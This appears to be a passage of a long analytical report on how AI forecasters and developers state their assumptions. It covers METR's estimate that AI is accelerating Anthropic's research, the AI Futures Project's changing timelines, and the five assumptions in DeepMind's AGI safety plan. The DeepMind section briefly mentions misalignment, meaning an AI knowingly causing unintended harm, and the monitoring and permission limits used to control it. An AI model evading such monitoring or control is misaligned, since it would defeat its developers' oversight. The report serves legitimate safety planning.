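| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Measured |
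| Improvement on well-specified tasks in general | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR | Judgment, drawing on the index and other evidence |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 percent | Judgment |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the scores, much as a Monte Carlo simulation covers only the inputs that vary. The analyst's choices matter more at the low end, because a result of 1.5 still means a large acceleration, while 1.1 means that Anthropic has hardly sped up. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores understating its models' abilities, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

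Critics have also questioned whether the scores show a faster trend or a single jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no other change in pace. But it argues that the internal models rule this out, and that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit the scores, but finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well.

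The difference matters more for the future than for the past year. Suppose scores used to rise 15 points a year but rose 30 in the past year. If the pace has doubled, they will rise another 30 next year, but if half of the gain was a one-time jump, they will rise only 15. Next year's scores are therefore a good signpost, provided the forecaster writes down both predictions now.

The estimate of AI's share has a weaker basis, because no index measures how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's pace may have risen simply because it gained the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the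 time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

METR accepts some of this. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it credits AI mainly for the current pace. Both accounts could therefore be right about 2025 and still differ on what is keeping progress fast today. They also lead to different forecasts, because help from AI should grow as models improve, while a training method may give most of its benefit once.

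Even if the figure of 1.9 is correct, drawing conclusions about researchers from it requires further assumptions, which Cotra (2026) works through in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works for METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version. AI capability grows through larger training runs and better software. If each normally contributes half of the growth, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate while training runs grow at their usual rate (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If software normally contributes two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

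Better software in turn requires both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling progress without more computing power then takes nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and for discoveries becoming harder to make, which is close to Anthropic employees' informal reports of about twelve times. But if progress rose only with the cube root of labor, tripling it would take 27 times the labor. The exponent would be a load-bearing assumption in any forecast that relies on researchers' productivity, and METR did not measure it.

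### Recording evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says it redacted the material because it could help other developers move faster. Cotra says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and Mowshowitz says they cover the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

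Readers can therefore examine the index but not the argument about causes, which a forecaster needs to predict whether the acceleration will grow. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers, including Anthropic, and found that, apart from the exceptions it noted, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. That report addressed a different question, about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, and may have needed fewer commercially sensitive facts.

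A public register can still describe evidence that its readers can't see. METR has started to do this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For each load-bearing step, the register can state who saw the evidence, what kind it was, who withheld it and why. It can also rate the strength of knowledge, as Rydmark suggested for military plans. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations remain quite uncertain. The rating here should therefore be modest, and publishing all the evidence might not have settled the question.

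The forecaster can also show how much the forecast depends on trusting METR by publishing it twice, once with AI causing 80 percent of the acceleration and once with, say, 30 percent. If the two dates are a month apart, the redactions hardly matter to the reader. If they are two years apart, the forecast rests mainly on evidence that nobody outside the two organizations can check.

METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of how future models would perform, but Anthropic kept them out of the published version. Once those models are on sale, the forecasts should be much less useful to competitors, and Anthropic could release them so they can be compared with the actual results. A register entry could set a date for asking again whether they can be released.

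### What Anthropic's August report left out

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of these risks, and METR has twice reviewed the part on automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The February report also depended substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests. METR's updated review did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

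By August the risk of gradual acceleration had become the main issue. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, explains that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

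Brinsa reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

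The public wording was accurate in that 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare would treat the two figures very differently. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by looking at how close an estimate is to the limit as well as which side it is on. A register should do the same by giving the estimate, its range and the threshold together.

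METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says the company may have crossed its early-warning threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the company had not crossed it.

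### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety policy. Zinner explains that Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Normal progress is what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without such help.

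METR's figure of 1.9 is not a direct answer to this question, because METR compared the current pace with that of an earlier period when AI may already have been helping. If AI had made that earlier period 10 percent faster, the speed-up relative to no AI help would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1. A small change in the baseline would therefore move the estimate across the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

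On November 2, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. A document published with its Mythos 5.2 model on November 9 stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet it. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The announcement is compatible with the document because it concerned the company's direction, while the document assessed only Mythos 5.2.

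There is a good argument for counting expectations, because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic acknowledged in its November 2 filing that it had noticed an earlier significant acceleration only after it happened. Dewar's reasoning about lead times also supports counting expectations, since by the time a sign is observed, it may be too late to prepare.

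The drawback is that outsiders can't verify the forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, no later result could show that the expectation was wrong. A register entry could fix this by recording the expected threshold and the observed figure separately, each with its own date and evidence. If Anthropic expected acceleration by a factor of 2.5 by mid-2027, for example, and the measured factor was still 1.9 then, readers would know that the assumption needed revising.

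## The AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project used it to move its forecast dates roughly a year or more earlier. The group had already changed its dates several times since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025. It usually explained why, so readers can match its revisions to assumptions and ask whether anyone could have listed them beforehand.

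The dates are easy to confuse because they refer to four different milestones. A superhuman coder could replace an AI company's programmers even if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. An automated coder is somewhat weaker, but good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The superhuman AI researcher in the 2027 forecast makes human researchers unnecessary as well as programmers. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

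The forecasters also disagree with each other, so the table lists each person's forecast separately. The dates are the ones they published after using their judgment to adjust their models' results.

| Date | Forecaster | Subject | Published figure | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Eli Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | First model |
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
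| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | New model of how AI speeds up research |
| February 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo | Progress compared with *AI 2027* | About 65 percent of the predicted pace | Comparison with data from 2025 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Shorter doubling time, lower required horizon |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Shorter doubling time |
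| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | November 2027 | New methods alongside the time horizon |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | January 2030 | New methods alongside the time horizon |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | January 2029 | First forecast |
| November 2026 | All six authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

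### A fixed number in the first model

The April 2025 model started from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that would count as a superhuman coder, 10 years for Lifland and 1.5 months for Nikola Jurkovic, and extended the trend until it reached that horizon. They gave about 40 percent of the weight to an exponential trend and about the same to one in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. They then added a few months for the system to become cheap, and shortened the total to allow for AI's help with research.

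In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code. The forecasters had drawn many inputs from ranges, but they used exactly 10 percent in every run of the faster trend. According to titotal, this number was one of the most influential in the model, and the forecasters had not explained why they chose it.

In the toy timeline model, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the total never exceeds 45 months (4.5 / 0.1). At 2,000 working hours a year, the horizon must double about 10 times to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months, and about 16 times to reach Lifland's requirement of 10 years. With a constant doubling time, that takes 45 months for Jurkovic's requirement and 73 for Lifland's. With shrinking doubling times, it takes 29 and 37. The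 forecasters' disagreement therefore changes the timeline by more than two years if the doubling time is constant and by eight months if it shrinks, before any allowance for AI's help.

Another reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland first replied that so large a shift in the median showed the starting point did matter, then agreed that the model behaved unreasonably at very low starting horizons. A later version treated the 10 percent as uncertain. Lifland also agreed to drop one argument for the faster trend, that companies were releasing new models sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, shorter release delays would make recent progress look faster than it was.

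Lifland and titotal continued to disagree about method. The critique gives good reasons not to trust the model's dates, but it doesn't offer better dates, and a flawed model can still give the right date.

### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with a larger one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model also begins by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the length at which an AI would count as an automated coder. The forecasters call this length a guess. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80 percent success would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. These are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at four months per doubling.

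The model then replaces calendar time with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better software. If the horizon doubles whenever effective compute triples, and effective compute grows ninefold a year, the horizon doubles every 6 months. If a shortage of chips or money cuts that growth to threefold a year, doubling takes 12 months. AI that helps with research shortens the doubling time because it makes software improve faster.

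The forecasters also assume that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. They reason that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the time horizon infinite, and an exponential trend never reaches infinity. When Kokotajlo switched to a plain exponential and left the other inputs alone, the forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. A plain exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

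The data do not clearly support the forecasters' choice to model doubling times as shrinking. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Two separate straight lines fit best on the three measures that had sped up, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, so the horizon seems to have switched to a faster exponential, with no sign yet that doubling times keep shrinking. Kokotajlo was also reluctant to treat the speed-up as evidence of shrinking doubling times, because companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning in 2024 and could not keep doing so at that rate.

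After the arrival of an automated coder, the model's next stage covers research judgment, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Faster coding helps less and less in this stage because researchers run short of computing power for experiments. The time to a superhuman AI researcher therefore depends mainly on how good AI's research judgment already is and how quickly it improves.

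In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Better judgment speeds up research, but new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes a year. If each doubling takes 30 percent less time than the last, as in the *AI 2027* model, even an unlimited number of doublings takes only about 3.3 years. If each takes 20 percent longer, the fourth doubling alone takes 1.7 years. With Lifland's median inputs, better judgment alone produced the slower pattern, but doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations. Growth in computing power can speed up progress in either case.

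The authors say that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They also adjust the model's results. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for a possible shortage of training data, since the model implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the range in both directions. One of his considerations was private information that readers could not examine, which pointed toward somewhat earlier dates.

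### A delay of up to five years, mostly without new evidence

With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doubling times shrank and September 2028 if they did not. The new model predicted December 2031, about 3 to 5 years later.

The AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. It attributes one year to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, one to including the computing power that experiments need, and one to new values for other inputs. Within that last year, 0.6 years reflected time horizons that had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied. The remaining 4.4 years of the five-year difference came from new choices about how to model the future or what to put into the model.

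One correction concerned an assumption the forecasters had not noticed. In their old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software improved twice as fast forever. That is wrong if each improvement requires more work than the last. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes one year of research, and each later one takes 50 percent more work. A team working at twice the speed would finish the first doubling in 6 months, the second in 9 and the third in 13.5. In the old model, each would have taken 6 months.

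The old model also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder. A bug caused about half of the overestimate, and an optimistic choice about how that help would grow caused the rest.

News articles soon discussed the later dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, showed that their personal medians had moved gradually. To reduce confusion, they also changed the default inputs on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. A returning visitor would have seen an earlier date even if neither forecaster had changed their estimates.

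### Grading a scenario by its pace

In February the group tried a method that did not use the model. It compared events with the dated predictions in *AI 2027* to estimate how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they added a note in July that it was more like 75 percent.

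The forecasters converted the pace into dates by stretching the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, 21 months becomes 32, so this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for that moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

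The percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58 to 66 percent. The individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but the two considered these higher figures less informative.

An error in the original scenario mattered even more for the prediction about time horizons, because the published graph did not match the model behind it. Measured horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model. AI's help with research was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping in early 2025. Both grades partly reflect a revised view of the starting point or the prediction.

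Stretching the scenario's timeline also assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the predicted pace. In *AI 2027*, progress accelerates sharply once AI does much of the research, so the early metrics are weak evidence of whether that acceleration will arrive on time.

### One AI system, two changed inputs

Kokotajlo had listed in December what would change the forecast. AI revenue growth of at least fourfold in 2026 would favor earlier dates, while a doubling would favor later ones. Earlier dates would also be favored if time horizons kept growing at the recent pace, though Kokotajlo thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

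The slowdown had not happened by April. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised tasks, results for newly tested AI systems and their own further analysis. Anthropic's annualized revenue was also still growing tenfold a year. Lifland's median for an automated coder moved to mid-2030 from early 2032, which was itself slightly earlier than his December median.

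Kokotajlo also cut the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. In a simple extrapolation that assumes the horizon at the time was one hour, reaching three working years (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old doubling time. The new doubling time shortens this by 19 months, to 50, and lowering the requirement to one year shortens it by another 6, to 44.

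METR's measurements support the shorter doubling time, while the lower requirement reflects an impression of how useful one system was. That system's test results also contributed to the new doubling time. Using the system as evidence for both changes is justified if it was more useful than its time horizon suggested, but double-counts the same evidence if it was only better than expected. The update does not say which Kokotajlo had in mind.

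### Replacing the required horizon

By August, Lifland and colleagues had stopped relying on the time horizon alone, because they could not say how long a horizon would amount to an automated coder. They added two other ways of setting that point. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift of an automated coder and d is the doubling time, the wait for an automated coder is d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)). Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one input at a time, using other values the forecasters discuss.

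| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 |
| Uplift today of 4 instead of 2 | 13 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 44 |

The required value now matters much less. Changing it from 20 to 32 moves the forecast by about 4 months, whereas Kokotajlo's earlier range of required horizons moved it by more than three years. But the method introduces a new load-bearing assumption about how much AI helps today. The estimate of 4 comes from an informal survey of Anthropic's staff. The range of 1.04 to 1.2 comes from a METR study, and METR thinks its results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

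Staff surveys have their own bias. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that an earlier METR study found that engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He also cites an outside estimate of 1.6 for the overall gain in labor productivity. A constant exaggeration would not distort the doubling time, but one that grew as staff became more enthusiastic would.

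For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates. The full model gave an earlier date than the simple formula because its uplift grows faster as AI takes over more coding. Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027. Lifland and colleagues call the agreement somewhat encouraging. The agreement is modest evidence because the same person guessed the inputs for every method and already had a date in mind. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been biased without noticing, although they mostly avoided looking at the results first.

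They also clarified whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Their earlier supporting documents had implied that the dates did, but the forecasters had given this little thought and some had assumed the opposite, so medians from different forecasters may have rested on different assumptions. From August, they based every date on the assumption that AI would advance as fast as is technically possible.

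### From METR's estimate to 2027

The November update rests mainly on an estimate that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its historical level, which Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment. The measured pace was 1.9 times the historical level, an increase of 0.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of that increase, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

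Dividing 1.9 by the pace without AI, 1.18, gives a similar answer, 1.61. The result depends much more on METR's two figures than on the method of calculation, so the table covers METR's plausible range for the pace and adds an even split between AI and other causes.

| Anthropic's pace compared with the earlier rate | AI causes 80 percent of the excess | AI causes 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
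| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

An AI speedup of 1.7 times in November would have been much more surprising than one of 1.24 times. In August, the chance of a November speedup of 1.7 times or more was less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. A speedup of 1.24 times would have been only slightly above the 1.2 times that the forecasters had also tried assuming for May.

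To get a new date, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing inputs but discarded every run in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May gave a later date, because in most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November, the speedup was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between those months.

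Discarding runs this way assumes that the model is sound and that one of its unlikely outcomes occurred, but the surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose a reader had been 90 percent confident in the model. The model put the chance of such a large acceleration at 4 percent, and the reader thought the chance was 30 percent if the model was wrong. The reader's confidence should fall to (0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3), or about 55 percent. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

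The AI Futures Project doesn't rely on the filtered model alone. Its simplest extrapolation assumes only that the recent pace of progress continues, without further help from automation, and predicts a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. This makes the forecast less dependent on what caused the acceleration. But two of the other extrapolations use Anthropic's reports on its staff's productivity and on how much of its research AI has automated. The methods therefore share much of their evidence with each other and with METR's assessment, so the range of dates they give is probably too narrow.

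A different assumption can produce a similar date. *Over eight months of progress in two*, written after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, reports a run of the AI Futures Model with a one-month doubling time and all other inputs at their defaults. The run predicted a superhuman AI researcher in January 2027. That result depends on whether one unusually large jump in time horizons would continue, while the November forecast depends on how much AI is speeding up research.

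### Objections to the November forecast

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the 80 percent. METR reported that faster growth in computing power for training was not a large part of the explanation, but did not rule out computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Using another researcher's model, Tadepalli estimates that doubling the growth of this computing power would by itself raise the overall pace to 1.24. Subtracting that 0.24 from the excess of 0.9 leaves 0.66 for AI's contribution, or a pace of 1.66. Tadepalli attributes even less to AI, expecting it and experimental computing power to be about equally important, which corresponds to the 1.45 in the table.

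Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures from Anthropic's staff. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team they would give up to keep their best AI, the median answer was 40 percent. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The survey probably understates AI's total contribution, because it compared the best AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. Even so, the question is better than asking researchers to estimate a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would trade.

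*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a different objection, about the tasks used to measure time horizons. It compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Forecasters could allow for a constant gap by raising the required horizon, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so horizons on real work are lengthening more slowly than the trend the forecasts extrapolate.

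Others accept most of the evidence but still forecast a later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the move toward earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

The step after that milestone needs separate evidence. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Tadepalli replies that METR studied only AI research, and that AI might still need data from other fields, which is slow to collect. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) likewise treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. The report leaves open whether the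 acceleration compounds, so the earlier date for a superhuman AI researcher could be right even if the date for a top-expert-dominating AI is wrong.

### What a register could have listed in April 2025

Several of the first model's important assumptions would have been easy to identify for a register. The forecasters gave a range for the doubling time, disagreed openly about the required horizon, and divided their weight between two trend shapes. The doubling time and required horizon account for most of the April 2026 revision, and the difficulty of choosing a required horizon led to the new methods in August. The expected growth of computing power and staff, which added a year in December, would also have been easy to list.

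Only someone who read the method closely or tested the code would have noticed the fixed 10 percent. The model's author might not have listed it in a register, since a number that never varies doesn't contribute to the range of results. Requiring an entry for every fixed number would have put it there, though titotal found it without that requirement in only about two months.

About three years of the five-year change in December came from how the old model represented research. An outsider who asked what researchers need besides their own time might have noticed that the model left out computing power for experiments. The model also assumed that software would not become harder to improve, which was less obvious, since its authors had missed it. Listing people's beliefs would not have revealed the bug, because it did not reflect anything anyone believed.

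Rebuilding a model independently is a better way to find errors like these, because the rebuilder must choose each relationship again. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. A similar exercise in April 2025 would have had a good chance of exposing the missing experiments.

Forecasters can also allow for mistakes they haven't found. In April 2025 Lifland moved the model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and felt vindicated when the December model gave an even later date. The evidence of November 2026 then pointed back toward earlier dates. Corrections to the model and news about the world had pushed the forecast in opposite directions, so Kokotajlo's approach of widening the range on both sides allowed for unknown errors more safely than moving the median.

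The largest revision in 2026 came from the source that was hardest to anticipate. Kokotajlo included coding uplift in the December list and promised to revise the model once reliable data existed, and the group did rebuild its method around uplift in August. But Kokotajlo expected little new evidence within a year about how quickly AI would accelerate its own development. METR's assessment appeared ten months later. A register entry for that question could have recorded the speed-up each forecaster expected by a given date, and how they would revise their forecast if someone managed to measure it.

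## Assumptions declared in developers' safety plans and tests

AI developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes. ABP applies directly to these plans because a developer has to change what it does if one of its assumptions fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan and names five core assumptions behind it.

The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least as capable as the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests its models for dangerous abilities and restricts access to any that have them. It addresses misalignment by trying to train the model to pursue the intended goals,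 and also by monitoring it and limiting its permissions, as a company would with an employee it didn't fully trust.

### DeepMind's five assumptions

The table shows how the plan depends on each assumption, and any signposts or hedges that Shah and colleagues name.

| Assumption | What DeepMind does as a result | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current approach to AI continues | Builds its safeguards on today's training methods | Two ways it could fail, without thresholds | None beyond a promise to reconsider |
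| AI has no ceiling at human ability | Uses AI to help people judge AI's work | None | The safeguard is itself a precaution |
| Timing is uncertain | Favors safeguards it can add at short notice | None | The safeguard is itself a precaution |
| Progress may accelerate | Plans for AI to do much of the safety research | Unspecified "early indicators" | More investment if AI speeds up safety research less than other AI research |
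| Progress is roughly continuous | Prepares only for the next few steps | Limits on the size, frequency and breadth of jumps | Wider safety margins and emergency work |

Shah and colleagues expect developers to continue the current approach until at least 2030, training AI systems with ever more data and computing power while improving the algorithms. The computing power of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and a study they cite found that electricity, chips and data would probably allow a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by 2030. Any rival approach would start without the same investment or trained staff.

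They describe two ways the assumption could fail. If progress stalls, much of their research will matter less, but the danger will also be smaller. If a new approach replaces the current one, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate. Under Dewar's fifth step, they would imagine the second case now and work out what to prepare, but they say only that they would have to rethink the plan.

A stall looks unlikely in the near term on evidence from 2026, because METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months. That evidence is less reassuring about whether a different approach will replace the current one. Shah and colleagues argue that researchers have little incentive to explore alternatives while the current approach works, but AI that does much of the research could make exploring them easy. The assumption that the current approach continues is therefore more likely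 to fail if progress accelerates.

Shah and colleagues support the assumption that AI has no ceiling at human ability by pointing to tasks on which AI is already superhuman. The best chess program, for example, has an expected win rate of 98.8 percent against the highest-rated human in history. They also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at human level and found none. DeepMind hopes to use AI to help people judge an AI system's work when they can't do so unaided, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. AI's breakthroughs in mathematics in 2026 strengthen the case for this precaution. If the assumption proved false, DeepMind would have spent money on help it didn't need, but the plan would be no less safe.

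The evidence for uncertain timing is that forecasts disagree and keep changing. Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that DeepMind could add quickly to its existing training process. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast supports that choice, but hardly any forecast could refute an assumption that timing is uncertain. A more useful register entry, which a drill could test, would be that DeepMind can put its safeguards in place within, say, six months of deciding it needs them.

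### Acceleration and continuity

Shah and colleagues use a growth model to explain how progress might accelerate. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort put into improving it. The growth rate of A is θA^(−β)I^λ, where θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

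When β is 1, an r of 0.83 means each doubling of efficiency takes about an eighth longer than the last, and an r of 1.2 means each takes about an eighth less time. The best data, from computer chess, give an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above or below 1. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its growth estimates upward, and any increase in the stock of computers, which biases them downward.

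By late 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic had made acceleration more than a theoretical possibility. It doesn't show that r is greater than 1, because one speed-up doesn't show whether the next will be larger. DeepMind's response to acceleration is to have AI do more of the safety research too. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety research and other AI research at similar rates at first, but say the longer term is hard to predict. A register could track both rates as a signpost for whether they stay similar.

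The safety of DeepMind's plan depends most directly on continuity, the assumption that AI's general abilities grow fairly smoothly with inputs such as computing power and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. The company relies on continuity when it tests its safeguards on today's models and leaves the risks of superintelligence for later.

Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. That is good evidence against enormous jumps, but a model predicted to score 40 percent could score 60 and exceed a danger threshold of 50. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step.

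They can accept sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. These limits are the closest thing to signposts for any of the five assumptions, but they need numbers. For example, a register could define failure as two jumps from below 10 percent to above 90 percent on unrelated tasks within a year.

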